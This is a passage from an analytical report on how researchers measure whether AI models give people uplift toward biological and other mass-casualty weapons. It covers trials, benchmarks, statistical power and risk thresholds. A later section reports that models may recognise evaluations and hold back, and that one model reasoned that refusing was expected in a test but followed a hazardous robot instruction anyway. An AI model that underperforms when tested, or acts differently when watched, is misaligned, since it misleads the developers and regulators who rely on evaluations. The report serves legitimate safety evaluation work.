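An official who watched the average would see modest progress, even though the share of people able to finish had risen from 7 in 100 to 36 in 100. The average can also overstate people's ability to finish. If the last score had started at 0.01, the average would still have been 0.68, which suggests that most of the work is done, but fewer than one person in 100 would finish.

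The lowest score reflects the change and is simple to explain, but it leaves out the other scores. Scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 have the same minimum as the original set, although the chance of finishing is only about one-sixth as high. The product includes every step, so it suits a chain best. Righetti's six-parameter model uses this approach. It starts with the number of people who have the resources and intent, then covers technical and operational success, escalation into an epidemic, and deaths.

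Averages are still useful within a step. If three tests measure the same skill, averaging them reduces the noise. If a step has two alternative methods, its score should be the chance that at least one of them works. Suppose a new service offers a second way to do the last step, which has a 0.4 chance of working, independent of the first method's 0.1. The score for the step becomes 1 − (0.9 × 0.6), or 0.46, and the chance of finishing the whole chain rises from 0.07 to about 0.34. A sensible joint indicator would average the tests of each skill, combine the alternative methods for each step, and then multiply across the steps.

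Multiplying the scores works only if they are probabilities. Red, amber and green ratings or marks out of five are not probabilities, so their product has no clear meaning. The result is also most sensitive to the step that people usually know least about. If the 0.1 could really be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.2, the overall chance could range from under 4% to nearly 15%. An error of 0.05 in one of the 0.9s would change the result by only about a twentieth. Extra money for testing should therefore usually go to the weakest step, even though the others may be much easier to test. It also makes sense to publish the separate scores alongside the product, so that people can see which step changed.

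### From a sign to a response

Panjabi complains that nothing followed when Bill Gates warned that AI had crossed several thresholds in 2026, including one for biological attacks. Nobody had decided in advance what should happen if a threshold was crossed. Panjabi wants each warning sign paired with an action. For example, if someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that once required expert judgement, independent evaluators would test models before release.

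Independent testing of models is a good idea, but it mainly shows whether the sign has appeared. Governments would still have to decide what to do about a model that failed. Watermarks and tracing tools, his proposed action for suspicious DNA orders, are also mainly ways to detect the sign. Expanding the screening of DNA orders, which he proposes if the hands-on experience needed falls, comes closer to a response.

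In the RAND report *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Berke and colleagues (2026) address this gap for biological design tools. They identify hazardous capabilities, set a risk threshold for each and link it to policy responses, including preparations that can begin before the capability arrives. They argue that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances, and that current governance can't respond to new hazards in anything like real time. The main improvement on the 2018 list of bottlenecks is that each development is paired with a response. The rules still need someone to monitor these developments, which RAND's planned observatory might do, and someone with the authority to act on the findings.

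The Federation of American Scientists proposes early-warning measures for AI more generally. It recommends better evaluations, benchmarks that measure what they are meant to measure, and monitoring after release. It also wants governments to have enough expertise and access to judge companies' claims for themselves. It asks policymakers to consider whether evidence about a risk is likely to arrive in time to change course, and whether anyone could collect it sooner.

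The Federation also wants indicators of changes in AI's overall trajectory, including how far AI is automating research and development. These would help determine how early every other alarm needs to go off, though they would not show that any particular weapon was closer. If the danger level on a test is 80, scores double every year, and a response takes a year to organise, an alarm at 40 is just early enough. If AI research speeds up and scores start to double every four months, the alarm has to go off at 10.

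## What have trials with people found?

Besides watching for warning signs, researchers can test whether AI models make dangerous work easier by giving a model to some people, withholding it from others and comparing how well each group does. Such trials take months, and newer models usually come out before the results do, so a result means little unless readers know when the tested models were released.

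The earliest trials measured only what people could write down. RAND asked 15 small teams to plan a biological attack, randomly assigning some to use only the internet and others to use a language model from the summer of 2023 as well. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups. Gupta and colleagues, who reviewed earlier trials before reporting their own at Amazon, give a p-value of 0.64 for this comparison. If the models had made no difference, chance would still have produced a gap at least this large 64% of the time. OpenAI's trial with GPT-4, which involved 50 experts and 50 students, found at most a mild benefit.

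Later models did better. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, people who used Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high on written plans as the comparison group, and those who used the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. But each group had only eight to ten people, so one or two unusually good or bad plans could have changed the ratios a lot.

By then, AI models were also scoring highly on written tests of practical knowledge. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Nobody knew whether a beginner could turn such answers into successful laboratory work. The few trials in real laboratories had involved ten people or fewer.

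### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested this. The research organisation Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Righetti, who built the bioterrorism model described earlier, was a senior author. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI model developers. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

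The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and half studied biological sciences. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models. They then had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions.

The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 from the start and GPT-5 for about the last two weeks. The companies' safety filters were off, so refusals should not have limited what participants could do. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet group, including the summaries that search engines generate. Neither group could ask a person for help.

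Participants worked on five harmless tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions. Participants had to work out a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and teach themselves to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

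The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With AI models (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids accurately | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) |
| Growing cells | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) |
| Assembling DNA | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) |
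| Producing a harmless virus | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and the AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference on this task was significant, with 80% of the AI group succeeding compared with 63% of the other group. This is decent evidence of a real benefit, but Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. If the models had no effect on any task, four independent tests would still produce at least one "significant" result almost a fifth of the time.

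Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the model, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. On this estimate, there was about an 86% chance that AI access helped at all, but very little chance that it tripled people's success.

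The same model estimated a 1.32-fold improvement on the three core tasks together, even though slightly fewer people in the AI group completed them. It treats the tasks as related, so better results at growing cells raise its estimate for the whole sequence. This is a reasonable way to learn something from nine completions, but Hong and colleagues chose the method after the trial, and the estimate depends on assuming that the AI's help carries over from one task to another.

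The AI group also got further before giving up or running out of time. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and every step except the final one in assembling DNA was reached by a larger share of the AI group. This count can overstate the AI group's advantage, because people who get ahead early in a task tend to stay ahead, so one early lead can be counted at several steps. Hong and colleagues allowed for this by considering only the furthest step each person reached. For each task, they calculated a probability of between 81% and 96% that the AI group tended to get further.

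Getting further in the early steps matters if people have longer than eight weeks, because someone who has already found a method and the right materials can keep practising. But an attempt that stalls at the fourth of five steps produces nothing, and an eight-week trial could not show how many of the people who stalled would eventually have finished.

### What surprised the forecasters

Before the results came out, biology experts and generalist forecasters with strong records predicted that AI would more than double the share of participants who completed the core tasks, from 12% in the internet group to 27% in the AI group. Both predictions were too high. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around an even larger effect of AI.

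By contrast, the forecasts underestimated how well beginners would do at growing cells. Specialists had expected this to be hard for them because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it without one. This suggests that such skills don't always require an apprenticeship, although the low success rates on the other tasks suggest that good explanations aren't always enough.

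Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells in a dish look like, which is hard to convey in text.

The AI group sent the models an average of 23 messages a day. But two in five of its members never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and people who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells. Some of this may reflect inexperience with AI, which better training or easier software could correct.

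The trial tested several hands-on steps of a threat chain, but not the whole chain. Even someone who completed all three core tasks would not have made a virus from start to finish. The laboratory was already equipped, participants did not have to obtain the materials themselves, and the researchers kept the tasks separate so that one could not lead into another.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

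The trial's low success rates seemed to support the view that hands-on skill was the main barrier. In the original analysis, 56 members of the AI group requested the right materials for assembling DNA, but only 12 of them finished the task. The other 44 seemed to have known what to do but failed at the lab work.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found a different explanation for many of these failures. Researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, read the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many participants whom the original analysis had counted as choosing correctly had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones.

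The notebooks allow a more precise account of the 77 people in the AI group:

| What happened | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but did not finish | 17 |
| Finished | 12 |

Only 29 people started lab work with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Choosing the pieces and the method is a purely computational problem, where a language model should be most useful. But the models of mid-2025 often gave wrong answers, and beginners could not tell which answers were wrong.

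If the 31 people with unworkable plans had received correct advice and then done as well as the others, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have finished, compared with 18% in the internet group. The estimate is probably too high, because people who worked out the right plan may also have been better in the laboratory. But it shows how much a model could improve the result by making fewer mistakes, without teaching anyone better technique.

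The reanalysis partly supports both sides of the dispute about tacit knowledge. The finding that 31 people had unworkable plans fits Brent and McKelvey's view that better guidance would help. The 17 who failed despite having a workable plan are better evidence for the sceptics, although some may have run out of time.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants. The older models were also much less reliable when users wrote poor questions, which beginners often do. Both findings suggest that a new trial might show more uplift, but they are weaker evidence than such a trial would be, because a model that answers an old question correctly might still fail to help a beginner later in the process.

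### Novices working at a computer

AI made a much larger difference when the work was done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests. Some problems took up to 13 hours. As in the laboratory trial, the models were mostly from mid-2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4 became available partway through, but only 11% of participants used it.

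Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English and film. They answered the shorter questions, alternating between problems where they could use AI and problems where they could use only the internet, so Zhang and colleagues could compare each person's performance under the two conditions. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most did one longer task, either with AI or without it.

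Accuracy was just over 17% among novices with AI and about 5% among those without, so it was about three and a half times as high with AI. The headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer instead of the percentage correct. The figures agree, because 5% accuracy means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a chance of about 18%.

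People with AI did better on seven of the eight sets of tests. The average scores varied widely from task to task.

| Task | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Questions on working with human pathogens | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Designing DNA fragments with code | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| Long virology design task | 0.58 | 0.53 |

The exception was the long virology task. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper that contained the key information, so the task tested whether participants could understand the paper, although finding it might have been an important part of the models' help. Participants' instructions also accidentally left out a section. The result is therefore only weak evidence that AI cannot help with long projects, but it suggests that some of the gain on the other tasks came from finding information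 quickly.

Novices using AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On virology troubleshooting, for example, the novices averaged 0.28 and the experts 0.22. The experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, whereas novices could take up to an hour and a half on these tests. The comparison shows that AI can make up for much missing knowledge in a written test, but it is much weaker evidence that the novices had become as capable as experts.

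### When the model does better alone

On most of the tests, a good model working alone outscored the people it was helping, and many participants submitted a worse answer than one they had available. On questions about molecular biology methods, models alone scored 0.49 and assisted novices scored 0.25. On a broader set of practical biology questions, models alone scored 0.61 and assisted novices scored 0.42.

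Zhang and colleagues blame poor use of the models. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Although checking is usually sensible, someone who knows little biology may reject a correct answer or choose the worse of two answers. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

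The one clear exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, on which assisted novices averaged 0.28 and the best model alone averaged 0.21. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a person adds more when a problem is open-ended. However, some participants found questions from this test published in full online, which makes the result harder to trust, so Zhang and colleagues stopped using the test early.

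Trials in which a person types questions to a chatbot and copies the answers may underestimate what someone could achieve by handing the whole task to an AI agent. Novices scored zero on a coding task about screening DNA orders, whether or not they had AI, but every agent tested on the same suite of tasks, ABC-Bench, beat the median expert on the corresponding task.

AI made people more confident as well as more accurate. When participants with AI said they were completely certain, they scored about 0.45 on average, compared with 0.35 for equally certain people without it. That is still a serious weakness in any process with several steps, because someone who needed four correct answers in a row would succeed only about 4% of the time if each had an independent 45% chance of being right.

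### Did safeguards get in the way?

Unlike Hong and colleagues' participants, these people used models with their ordinary safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, and conclude that these hardly reduced dangerous use.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The figure comes from software that labelled participants' written comments, so it counts people who did not mention a problem. Some of them may never have asked anything a safeguard would block. The percentages also correspond to 77 records in the AI condition, but the study had only 57 participants, so some people seem to have been counted more than once.

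The labels themselves look unreliable. The software found signs of a refusal by a language model in 25% of the records from people with AI, but also in 22% of those from people without it. The safeguards of mid-2025 may well have been weak, since the large gains in scores suggest that they blocked little. But the 89.6% figure is a poor measure of how weak they were, and it does not apply to the stricter filters some companies have since introduced.

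Zhang and colleagues also suggest that AI may be making tacit technical knowledge less of a barrier. Their results support this only for knowledge that people can use at a computer. A beginner who can choose the right answer about a failed experiment may still be unable to fix it, and Zhang and colleagues call the effect on physical laboratory work an "urgent open question". *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, which reviews both trials, also suggests that AI may help people much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work.

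### Amazon's trial across four weapon classes

Most trials have concerned biology, but a study that Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tested a model that Amazon had not yet released and did not name it, so outsiders cannot tell how it compares with the models in the other trials. As in RAND's study, participants wrote plans that nobody carried out.

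Amazon invited more than 7,000 people and accepted those with a little relevant training but no degree in the subject. The nuclear class required no training. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with more expertise, reasoning that they could already plan an attack without AI. The study therefore provides no evidence about the trained scientists who appear in Anthropic's misuse cases.

In each weapon class, participants belonged to one of three groups:

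- The crossover group wrote a plan without the model on one day, then revised it with the model's help on another.
- The control group wrote a plan without the model and did not return.
- The treatment group used the model from the start and did not return.

People without the model had a search engine. Gupta and colleagues measured how much the model helped people write new plans by comparing the treatment group's plans with all the plans that people had first written without AI. They measured how much it helped with revision by comparing the crossover group's plans before and after the model's help.

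Nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement in the revised plans could come partly from having a second day to think. A fourth group that revised its plans using only a search engine would have separated the effect of the model from the effect of the extra time.

### How the experts graded the plans

At least two technical experts and two experts on how attackers operate graded each plan, without knowing whether its author had used the model. The technical experts had advanced scientific training or experience with weapons or nuclear reactors. The others came from academic research on terrorism and crime, or from military, intelligence and police work. If two graders' scores differed widely, another expert also scored the plan.

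The technical experts scored each step for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. The operational experts judged whether the authorities would stop the attacker and whether the non-scientific parts would work. Both groups also judged the chance that the whole plan would succeed.

When grading a step, the experts had to assume that every earlier step had worked. This fits the threat-chain arithmetic described above. It also kept a serious early mistake from lowering every later score, so the results could show which steps the model helped with.

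Under the rule described earlier, the model's help counts as material if it raises at least one of these scores by a statistically significant amount that is at least a tenth of the scale, in both new and revised plans. Because the experts scored many measures, Gupta and colleagues also applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter as the number of tests rises. With 20 tests, for example, each would need a p-value below 0.25% instead of 5%.

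Requiring improvement in both kinds of plan reduces the risk of a false alarm and prevents the extra day of thinking from producing a positive finding by itself. But it could also hide a real danger, because a model that greatly improved existing plans but was no better than a search engine for starting one would not count as giving material uplift. People who already have a plan may be the most worrying group.

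### Only one class crossed the line

Gupta and colleagues found that the model gave material uplift only in the radiological class. In the chemical class, it improved the operational parts of revised plans, and the gain approached the threshold, but it gave no technical uplift. They found no material uplift in the biological or nuclear classes.

They also ran three supporting tests on the plans people made with the model. The first measured how often the model's instruction was as good as an expert's, with a threshold of 10%. The second checked whether the model had given practical scientific or technical instructions for more than 70% of the plans, and it had done so for at least 96% in every class. The third compared the experts' estimates of success with the record of past attempts. The table shows the figures for delivering a weapon, or material in the nuclear case.

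| Class | Material uplift | Expert-level instruction | Estimated chance of delivery | Threshold from past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

Good answers are a poor measure of uplift. Experts gave the model almost equally high instruction scores in the chemical and radiological classes, but its help counted as material in only one of them. An excellent explanation adds little if people can find an adequate one with a search engine, or if they needed something other than an explanation.

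The thresholds in the last column vary because past plots succeeded at very different rates. In the records that Gupta and colleagues used, 214 of 387 chemical plots ended with someone using the weapon, compared with three of 42 radiological plots. The estimated 11% for chemical plans would have crossed the radiological threshold. A lower rate of past success makes the threshold easier to cross, which is odd for a measure of danger. The test also covers only plans made with the model, so it does not measure how much the model added.

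The published account of the radiological result is also incomplete. The rule requires an improvement in both new and revised plans, but the text describes a significant improvement only in new ones. On average, the technical experts estimated a 28% chance of successful delivery for new plans made with the model and 17% for plans revised with it. These averages do not show how much the model improved either kind of plan, so they are not enough to determine whether the result met both parts of the rule. Elsewhere, Gupta and colleagues describe the radiological result as only slightly above the threshold.

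Some of the totals do not match either. Gupta and colleagues report 527 participants, but the group sizes in their results add up to 531. They also report a total of 67 experts but list 46 technical and 32 operational experts, which makes 78, probably because 11 people served as experts for both the radiological and nuclear classes. Neither discrepancy is large enough to change the findings, but a company testing its own product should report consistent numbers.

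Amazon changed the model before release because of the radiological finding. It added training data aimed at the kinds of help that had caused concern, and updated the system that filters the model's conversations. The model no longer exceeded the thresholds when Amazon retested it under the same rules.

This is a good example of a threshold leading to action, and it suggests that developers can reduce some kinds of uplift once they know where to look. But Gupta and colleagues give no figures for the second test, so we can't tell how well the safeguards worked. The model would pass if the improvement in plans fell from 11% of the scale to 9%, while still giving most of the same help. It would also pass if the improvement disappeared, which would mean the safeguards were much more effective.

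### Trials with newer models

Trials with models released after mid-2025 have mostly involved written work by trained people. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, biologists with PhDs scored 1.97 times as high with AI as with the internet alone on a task about reconstructing a virus. In its 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, expert biologists averaged 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it, although graders did not consider even the best plans fully workable. Experts start from a higher level than novices, so these ratios are not directly comparable with those from earlier trials. But AI still improved the experts' written plans, which makes it harder to justify leaving experts out of trials.

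No trial of similar size has repeated Hong and colleagues' laboratory work with 2026 models. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such a study as something for the future. The best evidence about beginners doing physical work therefore comes from models more than a year old. Newer models give better advice about assembling DNA, which is a good reason to expect beginners to do better in the laboratory, but nobody has measured how much better.

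The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future version of the trial found a larger effect, a fivefold uplift. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. It makes sense that the risk would rise less than fivefold, because someone who can do the laboratory work must still want to cause harm, obtain materials and complete other steps. Forecasts of the overall risk also moved closer together after the forecasters saw the 2025 results and one another's answers.

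If a new trial found a fivefold effect, that would be strong evidence of change since mid-2025, because the top of Hong and colleagues' interval was only 2.62. A fair comparison would require similar tasks and participants, and a group with internet access but no AI. Such a group will become harder to arrange as AI spreads into ordinary search.

Stephen Turner and colleagues at the University of Virginia plan to use a Hewlett Foundation grant to study more systematically how well AI benchmark scores track real capabilities in biology laboratories, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. If they find a stable relationship, developers could estimate a new model's practical effect within days of finishing it, and reserve long laboratory trials for models whose scores suggest a large change.

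## Why do test results not settle whether a threshold has been crossed?

Developers cannot responsibly test the dangerous abilities that capability thresholds describe, so they test substitutes such as answers to written questions, harmless laboratory work or plans on paper. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) draws on hundreds of papers to examine the gap between these measurements and an estimate of actual risk. The gap has several separate causes, and fixing one usually leaves the others in place.

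### Written tests and laboratory work disagree

Models from mid-2025 beat most expert virologists on troubleshooting questions, but did not significantly change how many novices completed the core tasks in the largest laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is partly because experts write the test questions, in technical language, whereas novices have to work out for themselves what to ask. Benchmarks may therefore overestimate how much a model helps an untrained person, though the trial may also underestimate what novices could do with more practice using AI.

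Many benchmarks also stop being informative quickly. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the research organisation Epoch AI examined the tests that eight AI companies used. It reported that the publicly described benchmarks had all rapidly saturated, meaning that models scored so close to the top that the tests barely distinguished between them. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for questions that still distinguish between models. They used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. Many tasks were no longer informative, but a group of hard ones was, and recent gains were concentrated in that group.

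An overall score can hide such gains. Suppose every current model correctly answers the same 80 of a test's 100 questions. If a new model correctly answers ten of the other 20, where its predecessor answered five, its total rises only from 85 to 90.

The most promising way to connect written tests with laboratory work is what SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* calls "correlates of uplift". The name comes from vaccine research, where an easily measured immune response can predict whether someone is protected. During a laboratory trial, researchers would record where participants made mistakes and whether the model's advice caused them. They would then write test questions about those points and use them to test every new model. Developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a trial large enough to be reliable costs millions, so researchers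 could use the results of a few trials to design inexpensive tests for many models.

Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis of the DNA assembly task is an early example of this approach. But a link between test scores and laboratory success that holds for one generation of models may fail for the next, especially if developers start training models on similar questions. SecureBio also warns that a model's usefulness can jump once it becomes good enough, as happened with coding agents. So someone would still have to repeat the trials from time to time.

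### Too few people to detect a doubling

Power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose AI doubles the share of novices who can complete a difficult series of tasks, from 6% to 12%. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

7.85 × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.12 × 0.88) / (0.12 − 0.06)² ≈ 353.

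The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level, and a slightly more exact formula gives 356. The largest laboratory trial had about 76 people per group.

Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. About 75 people per group is enough to detect a difference that large. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and only 6.6% of the internet group finished them. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean a rise to roughly 12%.

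"No significant difference" means that chance alone could easily have produced the gap between the groups, so AI may still have had an effect. The confidence interval shows the range of effects compatible with the data. For the core tasks, the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's had a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut success by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

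A developer could reverse the burden of proof by choosing the largest acceptable effect in advance and treating the threshold as possibly crossed unless the whole interval lies below that effect. If the largest acceptable effect were a doubling, this trial would not have cleared the models. A small trial is less likely to clear a model under this rule, so the developer has a reason to pay for a larger one.

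Researchers can also measure outcomes that happen more often, as the laboratory trial did with its intermediate steps. Detecting a doubling from 30% to 60% takes only about 42 people per group.

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give significance tests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims. When there is no effect, this cuts false alarms from one in 20 to one in 200. But in the example above, it would also reduce the power of a trial with 356 people per group from 80% to about 50%, and restoring the power would take about 600 people per group. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues instead that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for such studies. It recommends describing in detail how AI changes what participants do, partly because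 regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer.

Detailed description is good advice for a pilot study with ten people, and correlates of uplift also require it. But a company about to release a model has to make a yes-or-no decision. The stricter significance level suits that company less than it suits a scientist announcing a discovery, because a missed effect could do far more damage than a false alarm.

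### When the baseline moves

Suppose 2% of people can complete a step with the tools available today, and each of the next five AI models multiplies that share by 1.3. The share rises to 2.6%, 3.4%, 4.4%, 5.7% and finally 7.4%, or 3.7 times the starting share. If the developer compares each model with the one before and acts only on a 1.5-fold improvement, it won't act on any of the five.

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run such trials. One described a "boiling frog" problem, in which gradual change goes unnoticed. Developers can also create this problem together. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several measure their risk relative to competitors, which could let all of them weaken their standards over time without any one appearing to.

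The remedy is to report two comparisons, one with the best tools already available and one with a reference that never changes. OpenAI's 2021 baseline is such a reference, but an old model with public weights might be more practical. Researchers could store a copy and give it to one group in every future trial.

Other parts of a trial can change while it is running. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Developers could prevent this by guaranteeing access to a fixed version until the study ends. People in the comparison group may also use AI secretly, which makes the two groups more alike and the uplift look smaller. The interviewees suggested restricted laptops and an "amnesty" at the end, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. In the laboratory trial, four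 of the 76 people in the internet group reported occasional AI use, and leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

Users also improve with practice. One interviewee thought that a complete beginner might get little from AI today but succeed after six months of practice. A trial measures what people can do with a model now, but a developer deciding whether to release it needs to know what they will be able to do with it in a few years. This difference matters most for models that people can download.

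### Getting the best performance out of a model

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance in a test. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers did not try hard enough to find it.

The format of a test alone can hide progress. OpenAI tested its o3 model on virology troubleshooting by asking it to pick one correct answer from a list. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which looks like no improvement. When SecureBio required the models to identify every correct answer, a much harder task, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44% (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*).

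Outside testers are also short of time. SecureBio had access to two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for about a week in April 2026, with the biology filters off. The model beat every human expert score on written tests, but results on longer tasks it carried out by itself were less conclusive. Someone who wanted to misuse a released model could spend months learning to get more out of it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that most evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. It suggests remedies such as testing versions of a model without refusals, giving models access to tools, and making small changes to their internal workings. Publishing how the score changed with effort would also help. If a model scores 40% after one day of work and 50% after seven, and is still improving, 50% is a minimum.

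Test results can also overstate a model's abilities. If the answers to a test leak into a model's training data, the model can score well from memory. Testers can guard against this by keeping some questions private.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it detects signs that it is being tested. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models are increasingly likely to identify certain tasks as evaluations. If a model hid a dangerous ability during testing, a threshold could seem further away than it was.

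Outside weapons research, *SayDo* (2026) tests whether AI models that control simulated robots carry out hazardous instructions. The models' visible reasoning suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of the cases where they responded once and 6% of the cases where they controlled the robot over many steps. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the cases where it suspected a test and 39% of the cases where it did not.

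Suspicion may not have caused that gap, because the most obviously dangerous instructions might make a model both more suspicious and more likely to refuse. *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes, and in one case a model reasoned that the "correct" behaviour in a test might be to refuse, then carried out the instruction anyway. Reading a model's reasoning also cannot reveal suspicions that the model does not write down.

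An experiment can separate these explanations. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tests a model twice on the same questions about hazardous knowledge, with one prompt indicating a monitored test before release and the other indicating unmonitored use by the public. If the model scores 70% in apparent public use and 50% in the apparent test, it is probably holding back in the test. Equal scores are weaker evidence that it is not holding back, because a model that recognised both situations as tests might hold back in both.

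### Ratings, cut-offs and the missing record

No one may carry out a weapon plan to see whether it works, so researchers ask experts to estimate its chances. Gupta and colleagues call such estimates projective and regard this as the most basic limitation of Amazon's trial. For biological plans made with the model, technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, while experts on how attackers operate put it at 19.6%. Amazon's rule used the lower estimate, so the result fell below the 4% cut-off, but the higher estimate would have put it far above.

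Researchers could check the technical experts by having them rate plans for harmless procedures of similar difficulty and then asking people to carry out the plans. If plans given a 20% chance of success worked only 5% of the time, the experts would know their ratings were too high. This check would not work for the operational experts, because nobody tries to stop a harmless experiment.

The cut-offs are also judgements. Gupta and colleagues chose two of them, 10% for expert-level instruction and 70% for practical instructions, after discussion with the experts. All four weapon classes exceeded both, so results on these tests did not separate the radiological class from the others. With a cut-off of 30% for expert-level instruction, only the chemical and radiological classes would have qualified.

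There may be no correct cut-off, but researchers can set their cut-offs before they see the results and then report what slightly different ones would have shown. Readers should know if changing a cut-off from 10% to 12% would change the conclusion.

Other tests use danger levels based on historical cases, of which there are very few. Gupta and colleagues found 89 biological plots in their database, none of which caused 100 or more casualties. Four caused ten or more, so the researchers treated 4% as a reasonable upper limit. The absence of a larger attack is weak evidence, because even if 3% of such plots caused 100 or more casualties, a set of 89 would contain no such case about one time in 15. Nearly all of the record also predates capable AI models.

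This problem has no good remedy, because better data would require more attacks. SecureBio points out that even an attack might not settle the question. The first person to succeed with AI's help would probably have almost been able to do so without it, so investigators would struggle to prove that the attack depended on the AI. Paskov and colleagues suggest combining trial results with forecasts and scenario analysis, which at least makes the assumptions visible.

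### What outsiders cannot check

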